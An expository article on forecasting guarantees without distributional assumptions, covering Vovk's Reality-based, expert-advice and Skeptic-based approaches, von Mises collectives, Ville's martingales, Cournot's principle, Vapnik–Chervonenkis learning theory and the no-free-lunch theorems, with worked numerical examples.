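# Forecasting without distributional assumptions: the Reality-based, expert-advice and Skeptic-based approaches to probability

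## The forecasting game and three ways to get a guarantee

Probability forecasting is the practice of attaching a number between 0 and 1 to an event before anyone knows whether it will happen. Weather services do this when they give the chance of rain, as do banks with loans and hospitals with patients. Most of the theory assumes that a stable random process produces the data, so that a good method can learn the process from a sample of past outcomes. Statisticians, game theorists and computer scientists have also worked out what still holds without this assumption, when the outcomes can be any sequence at all, including one chosen to make the forecasts fail.

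These approaches treat forecasting as a game. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) traces the idea to Abraham Wald in 1945 and its revival to work in the 1990s on calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the event happens in about 30% of the rounds with forecasts near 30%. The game has very few rules, but the theorems depend on small details of them, such as who moves first.

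### The protocol

Two players meet round after round. The mathematician Vladimir Vovk (2005), in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, calls them Reality and Forecaster. The protocol, meaning the rules on who moves when and who sees which moves, is this:

1. Reality shows Forecaster some data, x.
2. Forecaster announces a number p between 0 and 1.
3. Reality announces the outcome y, which is either 0 or 1.

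The number p is the probability Forecaster attaches to y = 1. If the event is rain tomorrow, x might hold today's air pressure, the date and the weather record so far. If x is empty, Forecaster has only the earlier outcomes to use. "Reality" is a name for whatever produces the data. The rules do not restrict Reality, which may be random, indifferent or hostile.

Both players see every move as it happens, so Reality may look at p before she picks y. Vovk admits that this is unusual for probability forecasting, since the weather, for example, does not respond to forecasts, but he allows it because his results hold anyway. It also covers cases where forecasts do affect outcomes, as when a warning of a traffic jam sends drivers another way. Other researchers give Reality less power. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) has both players move at the same time,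 and distinguishes an adaptive opponent, who reacts to earlier forecasts, from an oblivious one, who fixes all the outcomes before the first round. A guarantee that holds against a Reality who sees the current forecast also holds against these weaker opponents, but the converse can fail.

### Loss and i.i.d. data

A loss is a number that scores a prediction p against its outcome y, and smaller is better. The absolute loss is the distance between p and y. The squared loss is (y − p)², so a forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Meteorologists call the average squared loss the Brier score.

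An advantage of squared loss is that Forecaster minimizes his expected loss by announcing the probability he believes. If he believes the probability of rain is q, his expected loss from announcing p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q. Under absolute loss, his expected loss is q + p(1 − 2q). This is linear in p, so if he believes the chance of rain is 70%, he does best by announcing 100%.

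Under the same formula, even a Forecaster who knows q exactly expects to lose at least q(1 − q) a round, which is 0.09 when q is 0.9 and 0.25 when q is one half. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains with an independent 50% chance every day. In the long run, nobody's Brier score there gets below about 1/4. A large loss therefore does not prove that the forecaster is bad, because the weather may be hard to predict.

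To learn q, Forecaster usually assumes that the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). This is like drawing tickets from an urn, where each ticket carries some data x and an outcome y. Every round, somebody shakes the urn, draws a ticket, reads it and puts it back. "Identically distributed" means that the urn never changes, and "independent" means that earlier draws don't affect the next one. The share of rainy tickets among those drawn then settles near their share in the urn. Real weather breaks both conditions, since wet days cluster and the climate drifts.

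### The opponent who always contradicts

Without an assumption of this kind, Forecaster cannot guarantee that his total loss will stay small. Suppose Reality chooses y = 1 whenever p is below 0.5, and y = 0 otherwise. The forecast misses by 1 − p in the first case and by p in the second, which is at least 0.5 either way. After N rounds, the total absolute loss is therefore at least N/2 and the total squared loss at least N/4, whatever the forecasts were.

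In *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), Vovk, Takemura and Shafer credit this construction to the statistician Philip Dawid, who applied it to calibration. The event happens whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and does not happen otherwise. Foster and Hart give a weather version in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), where it rains on exactly those days when the forecast of rain is below 50%.

Even if Reality cannot see Forecaster's move, a deterministic method, one that always gives the same forecast after the same history, leaves him exposed. Anyone who knows the method can work out his forecasts in advance and write down the whole damaging sequence before the game begins. Under rules like Ji and Gu's, where the moves are simultaneous, Forecaster can make himself unpredictable by tossing coins. But Reality can then toss a fair coin too. Whatever p Forecaster picks, his expected absolute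 loss is ½·p + ½·(1 − p) = ½, and his expected squared loss is ¼ + (p − ½)². A Reality with no malice and no knowledge of the forecasts therefore does as much damage on average as a hostile one is sure to do.

Forecaster can guarantee only a trivial bound on his loss. If he announces 1/2 in every round, his absolute loss is exactly 1/2 per round, as *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) notes, and his squared loss is exactly 1/4 per round. This strategy ignores all the data, yet no other strategy can guarantee a smaller loss.

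### Three ways out

Any worthwhile guarantee therefore requires giving something up. Vovk's working paper of June 2005, the source of the players' names, classifies the options as Reality-based, Forecaster-based or Skeptic-based, according to the player each one relies on.

The Reality-based approach assumes something about how Reality generates the data, usually that they are i.i.d. Statistical learning theory is the main example. The assumption excludes the contradicting opponent, whose answers depend on the forecasts, and lets a researcher prove that a method which did well on past data will probably do well on new data. The assumption's weakness is that it concerns the future. Perdomo and Recht illustrate this with a basketball player's free throws. The player's past success rate can be calculated exactly, but no statistic of the shots so far can establish whether that rate will persist.

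Vovk uses the label "Forecaster-based" for what most researchers call prediction with expert advice. We will call it the expert-advice approach, which is clearer because Forecaster plays in all three approaches. It makes no assumption about Reality. Forecaster promises only that his total loss will be nearly as small as that of the best member of a comparison class, a set of experts or prediction rules chosen in advance. His regret is the difference between his total loss and the best member's.

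Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces regret through the i.i.d. case. A player guesses numbers that an adversary draws independently from one distribution, and his loss is the squared error. The best he could do is guess the mean every time, so it is natural to measure his excess loss over that strategy. Orabona then drops the assumption about how the numbers are generated and compares the player's loss with that of the best single guess in hindsight.

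One method for this game is to announce the average of the outcomes so far, starting from 1/2. Against the contradicting opponent it does badly but still satisfies the guarantee, because no constant forecast does much better. The forecasts begin 1/2, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, and the opponent's answers alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. After eight rounds Forecaster's total squared loss is about 3.13. The best constant forecast, 1/2, would have lost 2, so his regret is about 1.13. Orabona proves that under this method regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever the outcomes.

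The result depends heavily on which rules are in the comparison class. A rule that says 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds would have lost nothing on that sequence. But if Forecaster had used the rule, the opponent would have answered 1, 0, 1, 0 and he would have lost the full 8. The comparison therefore scores the rule on outcomes that Forecaster's own forecasts helped to bring about. In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, a paper based on a 2006 talk, Vovk treats this as a serious limitation because the comparison has a clear meaning only for a "small" decision maker, one whose choices do not affect what Reality does later.

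The Skeptic-based approach adds a third player. After Forecaster announces p, Skeptic may buy or sell tickets at price p, each of which pays 1 if y = 1 and 0 if y = 0. He starts with a capital of 1 and may never risk more than he has. If he gets rich, the forecasts were bad, and Vovk and colleagues use his capital to measure how bad. Forecaster tries to keep Skeptic poor whatever Reality does, and he needs neither an assumption about Reality nor a class of rival strategies.

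This guarantee cannot hold against every Skeptic. If the opponent always contradicts the forecast, a Skeptic who buys one ticket whenever p is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise gains at least 0.5 every round. But his bet jumps from buying to selling at 0.5. Vovk and colleagues prove that if Skeptic's bet changes continuously with p, Forecaster can always find a forecast at which Skeptic gains nothing. So this guarantee is also relative, because it covers only the bets that somebody thought of and that meet this condition. It also applies to the bets and only indirectly to loss.

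The approaches overlap. An algorithm with small regret on arbitrary data also has statistical guarantees on i.i.d. data, as Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi points out in the foreword to Orabona's book. *Forecast Evaluation and the Relationship of Regret and Calibration* (Derr and Williamson, 2024) fits scores for regret and for calibration into one hierarchy.

### Rain on alternate days

A very small data set is enough to tell the approaches apart. Let it rain on odd days and stay dry on even days, so that over eight days y = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Vovk and Foster and Hart both use this pattern, which is standard in the literature. Here is how four forecasting rules fare on it:

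| Rule | Forecasts | Sum of forecasts | Rainy days | Total squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | ½, ½, ½, ½, … | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Repeat the last outcome, starting with 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3/4 on odd days, 1/4 on even days | ¾, ¼, ¾, ¼, … | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 on odd days, 0 on even days | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The constant forecast of 1/2 matches the overall frequency exactly, and it is calibrated because it rained on half of the days with that forecast. But it misses the pattern. If x includes the date, Forecaster had the information needed to predict the pattern and didn't use it. Vovk calls this a lack of resolution.

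All four rules pass the test of overall frequency, including the one that is wrong every day. That rule repeats the last outcome, and Perdomo and Recht show that on any sequence the sum of its forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than 1. It is close to optimal if forecasts are scored only by their average. The 3/4 and 1/4 rule, which is Foster and Hart's example, is not calibrated, since it rained on every day to which it gave 3/4, but its loss is a quarter of the loss from always forecasting 1/2.

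*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) makes the frequency test stricter by checking a subset of days chosen without regard to the weather. If the subset is the odd days, the constant forecaster fails, because his average forecast is still 50% but it rained on every one of those days.

Whether 1/2 was a good forecast thus depends on the test, which differs among the three approaches. In the Reality-based approach, the answer depends on whether the days are independent draws. If they came from a fair coin, 1/2 would be the right forecast and the perfect alternation an accident with a chance of 1 in 128. In the expert-advice approach, the answer depends on which rules Forecaster has to match, since his regret is 0 against the constant forecasts and 2 against a class that includes "rain on odd days". In the Skeptic-based approach, it depends on whether Skeptic may bet according to the date. If he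 may, he can stake everything each day, on rain when the date is odd and against it when it is even, and turn 1 into 256 by the end of the eighth day by doubling his money at every bet.

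## Randomness as the defeat of gamblers, 1919 to 1939

If it rains on alternate days, a gambler can beat a constant forecast of 1/2 by betting on rain only on the days when it is due. In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises defined a sequence as random if no system for choosing when to bet would give a gambler an advantage. He wanted probability theory to be about random sequences in the way that geometry is about lines and planes.

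### Von Mises's collectives

Von Mises called a random sequence a *Kollektiv*, or collective. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, give his two axioms for an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s:

1. The share of 1s among the first N terms converges to some number p as N grows. This limit is the probability of a 1.
2. The share of 1s converges to the same p in any infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out.

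A selection rule determines whether to include a term using only the term's position and the terms before it. It may select the prime-numbered terms, or those that come right after a 1, but it can't select a term because that term is a 1. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … satisfies the first axiom with p = 1/2 but fails the second, because the rule "take the odd-numbered terms" selects only 1s.

Von Mises regarded the second axiom as a fact of experience, because thousands of people had taken betting systems to casinos and lost in the long run. According to the survey *Randomness*, he compared his use of this fact to how physicists had built on the energy principle.

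The job of probability theory was then to derive new collectives from old ones. For example, cutting a collective with p = 0.6 into blocks of three and replacing each block with its majority value gives another collective, whose limiting frequency is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

Von Mises never said exactly what counts as a selection rule, and critics objected. If any mathematical function is allowed, only trivial collectives exist. For any given sequence, some function selects exactly the positions of the 1s, even though nobody could know in advance which function it is.

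Between 1928 and 1935, Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each proposed allowing only rules that look for a fixed pattern in the last few outcomes, such as "bet after 1, 1, 0". It is easy to write an algorithm that produces a sequence immune to all such rules, but anyone who knows the algorithm can predict the sequence. Von Mises rejected the proposal because he did not accept that a predictable sequence could be random.

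### Wald's repair

Popper presented his version in February 1935 at the Vienna seminar of the mathematician Karl Menger. In response, Menger's student Abraham Wald proposed that a selection rule must be something a person could write down in a logical system. Any such system has only countably many formulas, meaning that they fit into a single numbered list, so there are only countably many rules. Wald announced in 1936, and proved in a 1937 article, that a collective exists for every countable list of rules and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

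The proof of existence alone is short. If a coin lands 1 with probability p and we toss it forever, the tosses that a rule selects behave like tosses of the same coin, so the probability that their frequency of 1s fails to converge to p is zero. Countably many probabilities of zero add up to zero, so almost every sequence of tosses passes every rule on the list.

Wald also wanted to construct a collective explicitly. For p = 1/2 and a finite list of selection rules, he checks, before writing each term, which rules would select it. He writes 1 if exactly the same group of rules has selected an even number of earlier terms, and 0 otherwise.

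Suppose rule A selects every term and rule B selects each term that follows a 1. Each combination of rules gets its own alternating sequence, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which supplies the terms that exactly those rules select. Only A selects the first term, so it is 1. Both rules select the second, so it is also 1. Both select the third, so it is 0. Only A selects the fourth, for the second time, so it is 0. The pattern 1, 1, 0, 0 then repeats, and B selects 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Whatever a rule selects is a mixture of alternating sequences, so the frequency of 1s in it tends to 1/2. For an infinite list of rules, Wald introduced them one at a time, at long intervals.

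The sequence 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 clearly does not look like coin tosses. It is a collective only relative to a list of two rules, and a longer list would give a less obvious pattern. Wald and von Mises both accepted this dependence on a list because any practical application needs only finitely many rules. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church suggested a natural list, namely all the rules that a computation can carry out.

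### Ville's objection

Jean Ville, a French student, was also at Menger's seminar. In Paris he had learned to judge a probability model by everything it predicts with probability near one, and the convergence of frequencies is only one such prediction. Another is the law of the iterated logarithm. Under this law, when someone tosses a fair coin forever, heads and tails each take the lead infinitely often, and the number of heads after N tosses differs from N/2 by at most about √(N ln ln N / 2) in the largest swings, which is about 1,146 heads at a million tosses.

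A collective need not behave like this. Ville proved in 1939 that for any countable list of rules, some sequence passes all of them even though the 1s never outnumber the 0s. Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein's *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* gives a compact proof that extends the finite construction above. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that Wald's own sequences have the same defect in reverse. Every 0 in them comes after a matching 1, so the 0s never outnumber the 1s.

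A gambler who bets against such a sequence can become as rich as he likes. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, give him an explicit strategy, which depends on how the lead of the 1s over the 0s behaves:

- If the lead grows without limit, he stakes the same amount on 1 in every round. The lead is never negative, so he never drops below his starting capital, and his winnings grow with the lead.
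- If the lead keeps coming back to some lowest level, as it comes back to 0 in 1, 1, 0, 0, the next term after each return has to be a 1. He can stake everything on it without risk, and on that sequence he doubles his money every four rounds.

The gambler doesn't know in advance which case he is in, or what the lowest level is. So he splits his starting capital among countably many strategies, one for each possibility, and the strategy that fits makes him rich.

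Selection rules can handle the second case, since the rule "take the terms where the lead is at its lowest level" selects only 1s. But once the list contains all such rules, any one-sided sequence that passes them must have a lead that grows forever, and selection fails to exclude these sequences. If the 1s are ahead by 1,000 after a million rounds, their share is 0.5005, and if the lead keeps growing this slowly, the share still converges to 1/2. Yet a gambler who began with 1 unit and staked 1 unit on the 1s in every round now has 1,001. The limiting frequency misses his gain because it depends on the lead divided by the number of rounds, which tends to 0.

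Shafer (2007), in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*, stresses a further advantage of betting. A selection rule only chooses when to bet, but Ville's gambler also chooses how much to bet and on which side, so he can raise his stakes as his capital grows.

### Ville's theorem

Ville called such a betting strategy a martingale, a word gamblers already used for doubling the stake after every loss. In *The Origins of the Word "Martingale"*, Mansuy (2009) finds that system in a 1750 dictionary and in Casanova's memoirs, and identifies Ville's thesis as the first mathematical use of the word.

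Ville did not allow his gambler to borrow, so doubling the stake after each loss no longer guarantees a profit. With 1,023 coins, a gambler can stake 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and if he loses all ten bets he is broke. In a fair game he wins one coin with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses all 1,023 with probability 1/1,024, so on average he gains nothing.

In general, let P be a probability distribution over whole sequences of outcomes. Before round n, P gives a probability pₙ that the next outcome yₙ is 1, given the outcomes so far. The gambler plays Skeptic's game at these prices, buying sₙ tickets in round n, or selling if sₙ is negative. Starting from K₀ = 1, his capital changes by

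Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ),

and he must choose sₙ so that it can't go below zero. Later versions of the game let a Forecaster set the prices without any P.

Ville's theorem links the gambler's capital to probability in both directions:

- Whatever the strategy, the probability under P that the capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C.
- For any event with probability below ε under P, there is a strategy that multiplies the capital by more than 1/ε whenever the event happens.

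To prove the bound of 1/C, let the gambler stop betting as soon as he reaches C. This doesn't affect whether he gets there. Each ticket costs exactly what it pays on average under P, so his expected capital after N rounds is still 1. Let q be the probability that he has reached C by round N. In those cases he holds at least C, and in all others at least 0, so his expected capital is at least qC. Hence qC ≤ 1 and q ≤ 1/C. The bound holds for every N, so it also holds for a game without end. The proof depends on the ban on borrowing, which keeps his capital from falling below 0.

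Now let A be an event with probability a < ε, and suppose a fixed number of rounds settles whether it happens. The gambler bets so that his capital always equals the current probability of A divided by a, which starts at a/a = 1. He can do this with fair bets because the current probability of A is the average, under P, of its probability after the next round. If A happens, its probability becomes 1 and he holds 1/a, which is more than 1/ε. If A depends on infinitely many rounds, he first replaces it with a slightly larger event that contains A, still has probability below ε, and is confirmed after finitely many rounds whenever it happens.

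For example, the probability of at least three heads in four tosses of a fair coin is 5/16. If the tosses come out heads, heads, tails, heads, here is what the gambler does:

| | Probability of the event | Capital | Next stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5/16 | 1 | 0.6 on heads |
| After heads | 1/2 | 1.6 | 0.8 on heads |
| After heads, heads | 3/4 | 2.4 | 0.8 on heads |
| After heads, heads, tails | 1/2 | 1.6 | 1.6 on heads |
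| After heads, heads, tails, heads | 1 | 3.2 | none |

He ends with 3.2, or 16/5, and would have ended with the same amount after any other sequence with at least three heads. He has to vary his stakes for this to work.

The bettor who turned 1 into 256 on the eight alternating days followed the same recipe. His event was the exact pattern, which has probability 1/256 under a fair coin. That probability doubles after each correct day, so he had to stake everything every time. A gambler who expects alternation but doesn't know whether the first day will be wet or dry can put half his capital on each pattern. He ends with 128 if either pattern occurs, which matches the 1 in 128 chance of a perfect alternation.

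A gambler who had prepared for a different pattern would have missed the alternation. *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment* (Shafer, 2008) describes a strategy of Ville's designed only to exploit frequencies different from 1/2. Before round n, it stakes a fraction of the capital on whichever outcome is ahead, equal to the lead divided by n + 1. Starting from 1, the capital after n rounds with r ones is 2ⁿ r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!. With 70 ones in 100 rounds, the capital is about 427, and if the frequency does not converge to 1/2, the capital is unbounded. On the eight alternating days, the same strategy reduces the capital from 1 to about 0.41.

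### Cournot's principle

In 1933, while the argument over collectives was still going on, the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published his axioms for probability. He treated events as subsets of the set of everything that could happen. Each event has a probability of at least 0, the whole set has probability 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, even for an infinite list of events. For endless coin tossing, the set contains every infinite sequence of heads and tails. The law of large numbers is then a theorem that the sequences with the right limiting frequency of heads have total probability 1, and proving it doesn't require defining which individual sequences are random.

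Lengths and areas also obey these axioms, so something else has to connect the axioms with actual coins. For Kolmogorov, part of the connection was the principle, later named after Cournot, that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) traces the idea to Jacob Bernoulli's book of 1713. Bernoulli proved that in a long run of independent trials the frequency is very probably close to the probability, and he treated "very probably" as practical certainty.

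In 1843, Antoine-Augustin Cournot compared an event of extremely small probability to a heavy cone balancing on its tip, which is mathematically possible but physically impossible. He argued that probability theory gains content about the world only by ruling out such events. The French probabilist Émile Borel proposed treating a probability of 10⁻⁶ as negligible on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. Maurice Fréchet, another French probabilist, coined the name "Cournot's principle" in 1949.

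The principle also has a weak form, in which improbable events happen rarely over many trials. Kolmogorov used the strong form, which concerns a single trial, along with the rule that the frequency over many repetitions will be close to the probability.

Collectives need a principle of this kind too, because a limiting frequency puts no constraint on any finite stretch of data. A sequence can start with a million 1s and its frequency of 1s can still converge to 1/2. In a 1963 passage that Bienvenu and Shen quote, Kolmogorov likewise objected that limits over infinitely many trials do nothing to justify applying the theory to the finite number of trials people actually have.

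Many German writers rejected the principle. The philosopher Johannes von Kries argued in 1886 that a large deviation from the expected frequency is just one more unlikely event, like a long run of successes, and that unlikely events do occur. As Shafer (2024) notes in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, critics today often make the point with a lottery, in which each ticket is very unlikely to win but one of them does. The usual answer is that the principle applies only to an event singled out in advance. Every possible eight-day weather record has probability 1/256 under the fair coin, so the low probability alone does not discredit the fair coin.

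Ville's version builds this condition into the rules by requiring the gambler to bet before he sees the outcome. In betting form, Cournot's principle is that nobody will multiply his capital by a large factor without risking bankruptcy. By Ville's theorem, this is equivalent to the classical form whenever a distribution P sets the odds. The betting form doesn't determine how large a factor is too large, just as the mathematics didn't determine Borel's thresholds.

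### Why measure theory won

The two sides met at a conference in Geneva in October 1937. Fréchet used Ville's result to argue against collectives and for Kolmogorov's axioms. Wald protested that critics had first attacked the theory for excluding some sequences and were now attacking it for not excluding enough. He also proposed adding selection rules to exclude sequences with any chosen property of probability zero. Fréchet admired the proposal but replied that it spoiled the simplicity of von Mises's picture.

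He was right about the drawback. In Kolmogorov's theory, a frequency that fails to converge, a lead that never changes hands and a gambler's capital growing without limit all have probability zero. One concept covers them all, so there is no list of rules to choose. Ville's theorem strengthened the case by showing that martingales can exclude exactly the events that already have probability zero. William Feller, reviewing Ville's first note on the subject, could not see why anyone would want to prove this.

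Even so, according to Shafer and Vovk, Kolmogorov's axioms became dominant in research and advanced teaching only after the Second World War. In 1953 the American mathematician Joseph Doob showed how to handle processes in continuous time within that framework and made martingales one of its standard tools. Discussion of Cournot's principle faded after the 1950s, partly because professional philosophers had taken over the question of what probability means, and most of them saw no need for the principle.

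*A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) defends von Mises, arguing that Wald's result is all his theory needs and that Ville's objection is not a real problem. It treats the theory as physics rather than pure mathematics, and argues that the usual axioms follow even without the randomness condition. This is reasonable if collectives only have to explain what a frequency is. But von Mises justified his second axiom by the failure of gambling systems, and a gambling system succeeds against some of his collectives.

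## Assuming independent data: statistical learning theory, 1968 to 2026

With Kolmogorov's axioms, a statistician can assume that the data are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Bernoulli's theorem then implies that, in a large sample, the frequency of any single event is probably close to its probability. A learning machine compares many rules on the same sample, so it needs a guarantee that holds for all of them at once. As Bottou recounts in *In hindsight* (2013), learning machines were a popular subject in 1960s Moscow, where Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis asked when the frequencies of a whole class of events come close to their probabilities simultaneously.

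Vapnik and Chervonenkis drafted their uniform law of large numbers in July 1966 and announced it in a three-page note in 1968. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) gave the proofs. In the 1968 note, they already cited building learning algorithms as a reason for wanting such a law.

### Choosing a rule from a sample

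The examples (x, y) are i.i.d. draws from a distribution P that Forecaster does not know. He has a class of rules that each predict 0 or 1 from x. The true risk of a rule is the probability under P that it gets a new example wrong. Its sample error is the share of his N examples that it gets wrong. Forecaster can calculate the sample error but not the true risk, so he picks the rule with the smallest sample error and uses it from then on. This method is called empirical risk minimization.

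Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, note that the theory allows P to be any distribution and the outcomes to be noisy, so the same x may come with a 1 on one occasion and a 0 on another. But the draws must be i.i.d. They consider independence a safe assumption for images of digits handwritten by many people. The assumption fails badly in drug discovery, where chemists have tested only compounds they selected by hand.

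For a single rule, the sample error is an average of N independent numbers, each 1 if the rule errs and 0 if it doesn't, and their expected value is the true risk. Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 limits how far such an average strays:

Probability(sample error and true risk differ by ε or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

This holds only for a rule chosen before anyone looks at the data, but Forecaster picks his rule because it did well on this sample. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, the chance that at least one of them gets ten heads is about 62%. Anyone who looked only at that person's tosses would wrongly conclude that the coin was biased.

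The remedy is to cover all the rules at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which statisticians call the union bound. With M rules, the probability that any of them has a sample error and true risk at least ε apart is therefore at most 2M exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2N).

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 10.6 and ε is about 0.023. So with 95% confidence, all 1,000 rules have sample errors within 0.023 of their true risks. ε grows slowly with the number of rules because M appears only inside the logarithm. It would be 0.014 for a single rule and 0.030 for a million.

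The rule Forecaster picks has a true risk at most ε above its sample error. Its sample error is no larger than that of the best rule in the class, and the best rule's sample error is at most ε above its own true risk. The true risk of Forecaster's rule is therefore at most 2ε, or 0.046, above that of the best rule. If his rule's sample error is 12%, its true risk is at most 14.3%, and no rule in the class has a true risk below 9.7%.

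The 95% applies to the procedure before the data are drawn. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, warns that this does not directly imply a 95% probability that this particular rule is good. One way to draw a conclusion about the rule is to use Cournot's principle again, reasoning that either the two errors are close or something improbable has happened, and then dismissing the improbable.

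### Infinitely many rules

Suppose x is the air pressure and the rules are thresholds, each predicting rain when the pressure is at most some number a. There are infinitely many possible values of a, so the union bound gives no useful guarantee. Vapnik and Chervonenkis noticed that many of these rules make identical predictions on a finite sample. Ten different pressure readings have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of predictions, but threshold rules can produce only 11, one for each place where a can fall among the sorted readings. In general, threshold rules can produce r + 1 patterns on r different readings.

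True risk still depends on all possible readings, and to get around this they imagined a second sample of N examples. If some rule's sample error is far from its true risk, its errors on the two samples will probably differ too. That comparison involves only 2N examples, on which thresholds produce at most 2N + 1 patterns. Since all the examples come independently from the same P, every way of dividing the 2N examples into two halves is equally probable, so a rule's errors will rarely pile up in one half. The resulting bound on the probability that any rule strays by more than ε is

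4 × (number of patterns on 2N examples) × exp(−ε²N/8).

For thresholds, this gives an ε of about 0.107 with 10,000 examples and about 0.012 with a million, both at 95% confidence. The constants are crude, but the result now covers an infinite class.

The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible pattern of predictions. Threshold rules have dimension 1. They can predict either outcome at one reading, but no threshold rule predicts rain at the higher of two pressures and a dry day at the lower. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the number of patterns on r points is either 2ʳ for every r or at most rᵏ + 1, where k is the smallest number of points on which some pattern is always missing. In the second case, the exponential term in the bound eventually shrinks faster than the number of patterns grows, whatever P is. A class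 has this guarantee for every P if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is d, ε is proportional to √((d + ln(1/δ))/N).

The number of parameters in a class of functions does not determine its VC dimension. Sterkenburg's example is the class of sine functions sin(αx), which has one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a suitable α can fit any finite set of labels.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf show that when the class of rules is too rich, a rule can fit the sample perfectly and still predict badly. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, with y = 1 when x is at least 0.5. A rule that memorizes the examples and predicts 1 everywhere else has a sample error of 0 but a true risk of 1/2, however large the sample.

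Even threshold rules are easy to learn only because no opponent chooses the examples. Vovk shows that an opponent who chooses each x after seeing the earlier predictions can make every prediction wrong, even though some threshold rule classifies every example correctly.

A small class has the opposite problem, since even its best rule may be poor. In 1974 Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed a compromise, structural risk minimization. Forecaster lists classes of increasing dimension and picks the rule that minimizes its sample error plus a penalty that grows with the dimension of its class. Sterkenburg argues that this justifies a preference for simple rules without assuming that the truth is simple, because Forecaster needs the preference to get the guarantee. Sterkenburg also concedes that the older advice to start with a small class fits badly with deep learning, which uses rich, generic classes.

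### What the assumption does with alternating rain

The i.i.d. assumption makes the past informative about the future, because a rule's error on the sample estimates its true risk on future examples. Sterkenburg calls this a kind of assumption that nature is uniform. The assumption also makes the order of the examples irrelevant, since shuffling them changes neither their probability nor the sample error of any rule.

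If it rains on alternate days and x is empty, only the second effect hurts the forecasts. The record 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 is then equivalent to 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, since both contain four wet days in eight. The only rules are "always rain" and "never rain", each wrong half the time, and the natural probability forecast is 1/2.

If x contains the parity of the day, there are four rules, and "rain on odd days" has a sample error of 0 after eight days. The finite-class bound still allows a true risk of up to 0.56. Reducing ε to 0.05 requires 1,016 days of data, nearly three years.

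Even with parity included, the data are not i.i.d., since odd and even days alternate. The learned rule still works because the relation between parity and rain never changes and both parities keep occurring.

Some theorems cover such cases. *Uniform convergence of Vapnik–Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling* (2010) extends uniform convergence to all stationary ergodic processes. In a stationary process the probabilities do not change over time, and in an ergodic one the long-run frequencies match the probabilities. Strict alternation qualifies if a coin toss decides whether the first day is wet. But the theorem concerns the limit, so it gives no figure like 0.023 for a finite sample.

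Someone must also think to record the parity. If x were the full calendar date, it would contain the parity, but no date would repeat, and a class containing every function of the date would include rules that only memorize past data.

### No free lunch

These guarantees hold for every P, which can look like a proof that learning works. In 1996 David Wolpert published theorems that many people read as a proof that it doesn't. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*.

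On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A learning algorithm specifies a prediction for each of the seven possible pasts, counting the empty one, so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every algorithm is wrong half the time, because after any past the histories include both possible outcomes for the next bowl equally often.

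Wolpert proved a similar result for rules learned from a sample. If we count only the errors on values of x outside the sample and average uniformly over all possible relations between x and y, the expected error is 1/2 for every algorithm. He concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on held-out data, would then have no better justification than picking the method that does worst.

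Sterkenburg and Grünwald first object that weighting all histories equally amounts to assuming that the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, so that the past carries no information about the future. The theorem then shows only that all algorithms are equally useless when nothing can be learned. Wolpert had put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes a different weighting. They reply that the uniform weighting also needs a justification, which he never gave.

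A weaker statement holds without the average. Every algorithm that takes only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In a standard textbook version, the sample covers at most half of the possible values of x, and for any algorithm there is some P under which its expected risk exceeds 1/4 while another algorithm's is 0.

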